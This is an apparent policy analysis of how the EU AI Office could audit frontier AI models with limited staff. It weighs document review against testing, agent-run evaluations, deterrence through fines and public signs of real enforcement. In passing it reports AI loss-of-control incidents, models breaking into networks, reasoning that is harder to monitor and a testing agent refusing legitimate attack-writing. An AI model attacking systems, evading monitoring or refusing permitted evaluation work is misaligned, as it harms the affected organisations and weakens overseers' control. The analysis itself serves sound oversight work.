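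Despite this conflict, the evaluators' reports give the AI Office a useful second opinion on most of the frontier models it supervises, and the Office only has to spend time reading them. The Office could learn more by asking how the company chose the evaluator, how much it paid, which requests for access it refused and whether it saw a draft of the report. As with a company's own reports, a reassuring report deserves less trust than an alarming one.

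### How the European Central Bank checked banks' models

The EU has organised a large inspection of technical models before, and its own staff supplied only a minority of the expertise needed. Large banks may use their own statistical models to estimate how likely borrowers are to default and how much the bank would then lose. Supervisors use the results to decide how much capital the bank needs to survive losses. A model that underestimates the risk therefore saves the bank money, much as a danger rating that is too low saves an AI company the cost of safeguards.

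When the European Central Bank (ECB) took over supervision of the eurozone's largest banks in 2014, it inherited many of the banks' internal models, which national supervisors had approved by different standards. In 2016 it launched the Targeted Review of Internal Models (TRIM). Mixed teams of ECB staff, national supervisors and outside consultants went into the banks, examined the models and their data, and checked how the banks used them.

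According to the ECB's final report in April 2021, the teams carried out 200 investigations at 65 banks and made more than 5,000 findings. The ECB allowed the banks to keep using internal models but ordered many corrections, which raised the risk-weighted assets covered by the investigated models by about €275 billion, or 12%. Risk-weighted assets are a bank's loans and investments, counted more heavily the riskier they are. At the basic capital requirement of 8%, the increase required about €22 billion in additional capital. The documents banks had sent their supervisors had evidently not revealed all of these problems.

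If an average investigation in such a review needed five people for ten weeks, 200 investigations would take 10,000 person-weeks. At 40 working weeks a year, that is 50 people working full-time for five years, not counting the time to write legal decisions. The ECB could afford this partly because it charges banks an annual fee for supervision. The AI Act sets no such fee for model providers, so the AI Office has to compete for money in the EU budget.

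#### What carries over to AI

TRIM's mixed teams worked because the ECB first wrote down how to inspect a model. A French supervisor and a German consultant could then examine a Spanish bank and produce results comparable with those of other teams. The standard procedures and reporting templates in the AI Office's tender could let teams of officials, panel members and contractors do the same. The AI Office could also keep the decisions for itself, as the ECB did.

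The comparison fails because the AI Office can't borrow staff on the scale the ECB did. Banks, consultancies and national supervisors had employed risk-model specialists for many years before TRIM, so the ECB could borrow hundreds of them, but few AI model testers work for governments.

Banking models are also easier to check than frontier AI models. A bank that predicts defaults on 2% of its mortgages can compare that prediction with the outcomes of thousands of past mortgages. There is no similar record of AI-assisted biological attacks. Banks also generally need permission before they make major changes to these models, so the model an inspector saw is usually still in use six months later. By contrast, OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Astra within months. A five-year review of AI models would mostly describe products that are no longer sold.

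Perhaps the AI Office should therefore copy the mixed teams and written methods but keep each investigation much shorter. It could start with a few models and repeat the investigations every year.

### Tests run by AI agents

AI agents could help shorten an investigation by doing some of the work. Building a test environment takes many of the same skills that OpenAI's models used to break into Zero Energy. An agent with those skills can probably set up copies of a network, check that each copy starts in the right state and look for setup errors that people miss.

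Companies already automate part of their testing, as Anthropic did in its audit for misbehaviour. In the Code, the European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* also calls for companies to run lighter evaluations, such as automated ones, at set points between full assessments. These don't have to meet the stricter standards for access, time and staff.

The AI Office could use the same approach to run a fixed set of tests on every new model within days of its release. The computing would be cheap. Testing GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy cost about $2,000 for a dozen runs. At that price, running four tests on each of 78 models (the highest number of yearly releases in the staffing estimate) would cost about $620,000 a year. Staff could then spend their time on models with surprising results.

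#### How much work this could save

The basic audit in the staffing estimate takes 12 person-weeks for each risk. If agents ran all the tests and did half of the elicitation, analysis and test-environment work, people would still do six and a half of those weeks. In the middle case, the number of testers needed would fall from 32 to about 17, not much more than the 15 full-time testers the AI Office may have now. The shares of work assigned to agents are guesses, and the calculation leaves out the people who build new tests. But automation seems likely to help the AI Office more than any hiring reform it could complete in the next year.

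#### What people still have to do

Some tasks still need people. Studies of whether a model helps novices in a laboratory, or whether it can manipulate people, need human participants. Officials also have to negotiate with the company, decide what a result means under the AI Act and defend that decision in court.

Elicitation can be only partly automated. An agent can try hundreds of prompts and tools overnight, far more than a person could. But a person still has to judge whether the score stopped rising because the model reached its limit or because the agent failed to find a better method. This judgment matters most for new kinds of ability, where neither the agent nor the person has many past examples to draw on.

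Automation also adds errors that are easy to miss. The testing agent may refuse to write an attack because of its own safeguards, and an agent that scores another model's answers may make the same mistake thousands of times.

The most capable testing agents also come from the companies that the AI Office supervises. Using an OpenAI model to test OpenAI's next model could give the company some influence over its own inspection. Using a competitor's model might expose one company's secrets to another. The AI Office could avoid both problems by running an open model on its own computers, but that model may be weaker than the one it tests.

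Human analysts should therefore read a random sample of the logs. If one run in ten has an error, a sample of 20 will include at least one bad run 88% of the time.

### The expertise the AI Office needs to keep

Logs record only what evaluators tried, so reading them won't show whether another approach would have worked better. Suppose a contractor confirms that the hypothetical company's model solves only 34 of 226 hacking challenges. If an official can't judge the contractor's elicitation, the AI Office has paid for a result that the official can't assess any better than the company's original report. To find out whether the score is too low, the AI Office needs someone who can work on the model for a week and try to beat 34.

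The regulator also needs staff to specify the work before a contractor starts. If the contractor and the company disagree about whether the contractor had adequate access, only someone with technical knowledge can settle the dispute.

A reasonable minimum would be 11 people working on nothing else: two experienced people for each of the four main risks, so that work continues when one of them leaves, two engineers for the test environment, and a statistician. The AI Office may have enough technical staff for this, but it probably doesn't have the right mix, since many of those in the AI Safety unit specialise in cybersecurity. In July 2025, the experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter called for 100 people in the unit and warned that nobody there had the job of following developments at the frontier. The contractors' regular briefings now partly fill that gap, if staff have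 time to read them.

The AI Office has until about 2028 to learn from its outside helpers. The panel members' first terms end in mid-2028, and at least one testing contract ends that December. Before then, the AI Office should have the code and raw results of every test it has paid for, and its own staff should have run each test at least once without the contractor present.

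## Dividing a small staff between reading documents and testing models

Until the AI Office has more testers, the manager of the AI Safety unit has to decide how its roughly 40 people spend their time. If 30 of them are technical and each works 40 weeks a year, the unit has 1,200 person-weeks of technical work available. A full evaluation of one model takes 64 person-weeks in the middle case of the staffing estimate, so testing all 20 of a year's models would take 1,280. That would leave the technical staff no time to read reports, build new tests or follow up on incidents.

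Reading takes much less time than testing. A careful review of one company's framework, model report and evaluators' reports might take five person-weeks, though this is a guess. At that rate, the unit could review all 20 models in 100 person-weeks. The manager could reasonably defend reading everything and testing almost nothing.

### The case for relying on documents

A company's engineers have worked with its model for months before release and know which tools and prompts bring out its abilities. An official team of three people with four weeks knows much less about the model. If the model scores lower in the team's test than in the company's, the most likely explanation is that the officials failed to bring out all of its abilities. So when a company admits that its model is dangerous, the AI Office usually learns more by reading the company's report than by repeating the test.

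Lying to the AI Office is also risky, since the Commission can fine a company for misleading answers. The Commission reserves the right to interview company staff during investigations and has opened a confidential whistleblower tool, as the Associated Press reported in July. Faking a test result would normally require several engineers to keep quiet, and any of them could report it through that tool. Whistleblowing protects less well against selective reporting, because an engineer may not realise that leaving out nine of twelve test runs is a problem.

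Many other regulators work from company files. Medicines regulators, for example, don't repeat clinical trials. They decide whether to approve a drug largely from the data its manufacturer submits, though they can send inspectors to hospitals to compare those data with patient records. This precedent supports combining document review with spot checks. But medicines regulators also have decades of agreed rules on what a good trial looks like, and AI testing has nothing comparable yet.

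Finally, a unit that tried to test every model for every risk would do it poorly. If half of the technical staff's time goes to other work, 600 person-weeks remain for testing. Spread over 20 models and four risks, that is 7.5 person-weeks for each risk in each model, compared with 12 for the most basic audit in the staffing estimate, and it leaves no time to build tests. A shallow test can be worse than none, because it tends to produce a low score, which the company can then cite as the regulator's own evidence that the model is safe.

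### How the Commission defends its approach

The Commission argues publicly that companies carry the burden of proof. Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier said in September that companies must prove their services are safe for citizens if they want to operate in the EU, according to *EU demands proof of safety from AI firms*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. AFP's *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* (2026) similarly reports the EU's position that the Act is powerful enough because it forces companies to assess and reduce risks under threat of huge fines or even bans.

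Testing comes later in this approach. In June, Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament that access to models would become mandatory "where necessary", as Agence Europe reported. In October, after the safety incidents, she said the Commission was "ready to take all necessary steps" to make companies follow the rules (Euronews, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic*, 2026).

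It makes sense for a small office to leave the burden with the companies. During a compliance dialogue, an official who finds a report unconvincing can send it back with questions and let the company do the extra work. But the official still has to know what a convincing report looks like, and the Commission has to prove its own case if it wants to impose a fine.

### The case against relying on documents

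In November 2026, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain sent their open letter to the European Council, where the EU's heads of state and government meet. Two members of the European Parliament, Reinier van Lanschot and Lukas Sieper, joined them, along with researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell. According to Uuk's summary, the signatories argue that systemic risk changed drastically during the year because the latest models acquired dangerous hacking abilities and some AI systems attacked European IT systems in loss-of-control incidents. They want the Commission to follow its requests for information by using all its other powers, including evaluations, fines and removal from the market. They also want EU leaders to back a Technology Stability Board for AI, an international body that Canada has proposed.

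Their best argument is that the heaviest duties rest on companies' own declarations. They propose building the capacity to verify those declarations, which is a fairly modest remedy because checking a claim takes far less work than searching for every danger the company may have missed.

Verification doesn't solve the whole problem, because companies also choose their own tests and thresholds. Suppose the company whose model solved 34 of 226 hacking challenges, or 15%, set its threshold for serious risk at 18%. Even if every number in its report were true, the report would not show why 18% is the right threshold or whether the 226 challenges resemble the networks that criminals attack.

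Martino Lena argues that more evaluators alone won't close the gap, since they would still be grading models against the companies' standards. Lena proposes that the AI Office maintain a public list of the points in a model's development where a company has to make a judgement. Each company would state what it decided at each point and why. This would make reports easier to compare and take little staff time. But a company can give excellent reasons for a test and then run it badly, so the AI Office would need to check the tests as well.

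The Boeing 737 MAX shows the danger of trusting a company's experts too far. The US Federal Aviation Administration delegated much of the aircraft's certification to Boeing employees, and the agency's engineers didn't fully understand a new flight-control system that contributed to two crashes, killing 346 people. Boeing knew its aircraft best, but it also had strong commercial reasons to describe the system as a minor change.

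Axel Voss's criticism is more about speed. In autumn 2026 he accused the Commission of failing to keep pace with AI and said its working methods don't suit such fast-changing developments, according to a POLITICO report that Uuk summarises. He called enforcement of the Act "not on the level" he would like. Voss belongs to the same party as Commission President Ursula von der Leyen, so his criticism is harder to dismiss as routine opposition. It doesn't settle how to divide the staff, because although exchanging letters is slow, a full evaluation can easily be slower.

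On balance, the AI Office should probably read everything and test selectively, concentrating on reports that find no danger.

### A middle course in four steps

The manager could divide the 1,200 person-weeks roughly like this. All the numbers are assumptions, but 30 people could do this much work in a year.

| Work | Models a year | Person-weeks per model | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read all documents | 20 | 5 | 100 |
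| Check selected claims against logs and records | 20 | 3 | 60 |
| Rerun two of the company's own tests | 10 | 8 | 80 |
| Full evaluation | 3 | 64 | 192 |
| Build tests and maintain the test environment | – | – | 268 |
| Compliance talks, incidents and other work | – | – | 500 |
| **Total** | | | **1,200** |

#### Read everyone's documents

The people who read the documents should also run tests. Each review should end with a list of claims that look doubtful and facts that are missing, such as the number of refusals or the time limit. If the AI Office formally requests the missing facts and gets a poor answer, it would have grounds to demand access to the model.

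#### Check some claims against logs and records

If a model report makes 40 important claims, the AI Office could pick five, some because they look doubtful and some at random, and ask for the raw records behind them. For the hacking result, it would request the logs of all 226 attempts and of every other run of the same test in the previous three months. Two people could then spend a week counting refusals, timeouts and broken tools. They could also ask the engineer who ran the test which results the company left out. The company shouldn't learn which claims the office will check until the report is final.

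Hungary has proposed putting EU safety teams inside the frontier companies, as Martino Lena mentions. Such teams could open the logs themselves, which would make these checks much faster. But two people at each of five companies would take up 400 person-weeks a year, two-thirds of the time the unit has for testing. People who share an office with a company's staff for a year may also become reluctant to embarrass them. Until the unit grows, visits of a few weeks seem a better use of its people.

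#### Rerun a few of the company's tests

Rerunning a test takes relatively little work because the company has already built it. The AI Office would first use the company's settings to see whether it also gets 34. It would then change one or two of them, for instance by doubling the time limit or repairing a tool. If the score rises to 60 within a week, the company probably didn't try very hard to get the model's best result.

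For most of these tests, the office needs a version of the model with its safeguards off. Getting this access through ten formal decisions a year, each requiring consultation with the AI Board, would take up a lot of the lawyers' time, so the office would do better to ask for voluntary access first. But a voluntary test doesn't give the Commission the power to demand stronger safeguards, so if the rerun reveals something serious, the office would have to open a formal evaluation and repeat the important parts.

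#### Evaluate a few models fully

With only three full evaluations a year, the unit could still examine one model from each of the three developers that probably release the most models with systemic risk, or look at one of them twice. The 268 person-weeks for tests and infrastructure would cover about three tests the size of AISI's Zero Energy and leave almost no time to maintain the computers, so the unit would have to rely on its contractors for many of the tests.

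### Choosing the models to test

With only three places, the unit should give priority to models for which a test could change its mind. Good reasons to pick a model include:

- the company's own results show a large jump in ability over its previous model;
- a reassuring score lies close to the company's threshold, like 15% against 18%;
- nobody outside the company has tested the model thoroughly;
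- an outside tester or a whistleblower contradicts the company's report;
- the model or a close relative has caused a serious incident;
- the company plans to release the weights, because it can't recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

Gaps in outside testing can appear quickly. According to Martino Lena, for example, Anthropic gave AISI no access to Mythos 5.1 before release. AISI can't require access, so when a company withholds it, the AI Office has good reason to use its legal powers.

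Another warning sign is that a model's reasoning has become harder to monitor, which removes one way to notice misbehaviour after release. The Scientific Panel held a special meeting on 9 October about loss-of-control incidents, monitorability and AI systems that improve themselves, according to the European Commission's *AI scientific panel*. Its members could help the unit compare companies on monitorability without running tests.

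GPT-6.2 Astra meets several of these criteria. It is much faster at breaking into networks than its predecessor, and OpenAI's models were involved in the Hugging Face incident. But the AI Office would learn little from another hacking test with the safeguards off, because OpenAI already rates the model as "Critical" and AISI's results support that rating. The unit should choose which risk to test as carefully as it chooses which model to test, and with Astra it would learn more from testing whether the safeguards work and whether the model stays within its instructions.

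If the criteria are public, companies may learn how to stay off the list, for example by reporting scores well below their thresholds. Some random selection would help, and it suits the checks on logs and records fairly well because the Commission can request any information it needs to assess compliance. A random full evaluation would be harder to defend in court, because the Act allows one only to fill a gap in the information or to investigate a systemic risk.

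### How much checking it takes to deter a company

Checks also influence companies that the AI Office never gets round to testing. Take a provider with an annual turnover of €40 billion. Its maximum fine is 3%, or €1.2 billion. Suppose hiding a bad test result would be worth €100 million to it, because the company could release the model earlier and with cheaper safeguards. If it cares only about money, hiding the result pays as long as

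chance of detection × fine < gain from hiding

At the maximum fine, hiding breaks even when the chance of detection is €100 million divided by €1.2 billion, or 8.3%. Above that, hiding would lose money on average. But the Commission may well impose less than the maximum, and halving the fine would double the chance of detection needed to deter hiding.

| Share of the maximum fine | Fine | Detection chance needed |
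|---|---|---|
| All | €1.2 billion | 8.3% |
| Half | €600 million | 16.7% |
| A quarter | €300 million | 33.3% |
| A tenth | €120 million | 83.3% |

At a twelfth of the maximum or less, even certain detection wouldn't deter the company.

Political pressure could push the fine down. Michael McNamara told Euronews (*EU rules on AI models become enforceable*, 2026) that the US administration might treat enforcement as an attack on American commercial interests, as it did when the Commission enforced its digital markets rules. But the Associated Press reported that the EU fined large technology companies billions of euros in the week before enforcement of the AI Act began. The Commission can evidently impose large fines on American firms despite the pressure, though it is much less certain that it would do so over a disputed AI test in one of its first cases under a new law.

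The €100 million figure for the gain may also be too low, since a company with an annual turnover of €40 billion takes in about €110 million a day. If hiding the result avoids a month's delay to the company's main product and is worth €500 million, the chance of detection needed to deter the company is 42% at the maximum fine and 83% at half the maximum.

#### What chance of detection the unit could achieve

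Suppose one of the 40 claims in a report is misleading and the unit checks five at random. It has a 12.5% chance of picking the misleading one, which is enough to deter the company if the fine is set at the maximum. But if the staff would recognise the problem only half the time, the chance of detection falls to about 6%, which is too low to deter it. Checking more claims could make up for this where the staff are fairly good at spotting problems. It wouldn't help in biology if nobody in the unit can tell a useless laboratory tip from a dangerous one, because the chance of detection would stay close to zero.

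So a few skilled people can deter more than many unskilled ones. They can also aim their checks at doubtful claims, which should raise the chance well above that of random checks. Even so, 83% looks out of reach for a unit of this size. If the Commission wants to supervise with few staff, it needs to be willing to impose large fines.

#### What the sum leaves out

Public findings by the AI Office may deter a company that is preparing a stock market listing more than fines would. OpenAI and Anthropic are both preparing to list, according to an article that Uuk summarises. A finding that one of them had hidden a dangerous result could cost it far more than €100 million, and business customers might leave too.

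Delay weakens the deterrent effect of a fine. At a discount rate of 10%, a €1.2 billion fine paid four years later is worth only about €820 million today, which raises the chance of detection needed to deter a violation from 8.3% to 12.2%. Managers who expect to have left by then may give the fine even less weight.

The sum also assumes that the company knows it is hiding something. Many bad reports probably come from honest mistakes, such as a time limit that was too short or a prompt that nobody thought to improve. The threat of a fine may make a company more careful, but it can't make engineers report an ability they failed to find. It could even discourage a company from looking if it thinks it is safer not to know. Testing finds such mistakes, so the AI Office would need to do some testing even if no company lied.

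### How outsiders can tell auditing from paperwork

The European Commission can send many letters and impose large fines without auditing any models. If it fined OpenAI or Anthropic over the summer incidents after reading server logs and interviewing staff, that would be serious enforcement, but it wouldn't show that the AI Office can test a model. Workshops and guidance are useful preparation for audits, but they aren't audits themselves. One example is the Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, which reports on an AI Office workshop.

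Five other signs would tell an outsider more.

| Sign | What to look for | Visible in early December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluations opened | Formal evaluations under Article 92, by company and model | Partly, through the Commission's statements to the press |
| Claims rerun | How many company results the AI Office repeated, and how many it could reproduce | No |
| Disagreements published | Cases in which the office rejected a company's conclusion, with its reasons | Hardly |
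| Technical staff on each case | Testers as well as lawyers on every team | No, only totals for the unit |
| Time from release to finding | Days between a model's release and a published result | Not yet, because there are no published findings |

The first sign is the easiest to interpret, and so far it suggests that the AI Office is reviewing documents, since OpenAI and Anthropic had received only requests for information when Stanciuc reported on their cases in December. The office may be testing other models quietly or with a company's permission, but outsiders would have no way of knowing.

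Constantin, citing Euronews, writes that the AI Office found the two companies' voluntary documents about the incidents insufficient. This is the closest thing to a public disagreement. But the public doesn't know what was missing, so other companies can't learn from the finding and outside experts can't judge whether the office was right.

The Commission has to protect trade secrets and shouldn't publish its tests, but every year it could publish how many evaluations it opened, how many claims it checked, how many scores it failed to reproduce, and how many testers worked on an average case. These numbers wouldn't reveal a company's secrets. Publishing them would also strengthen deterrence, because companies can only respond to a chance of detection that they know about.

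Speed will be the easiest sign to track once there are findings, since release dates are public. AISI published its Zero Energy results about two weeks after OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra, partly because it could test the model before release. The AI Office was still assessing OpenAI's replies in early December, more than four months after the company disclosed the Hugging Face breach. Investigating an incident may reasonably take longer than testing a model, but if an evaluation takes half a year, most customers will often have stopped using the model by the time it is finished.
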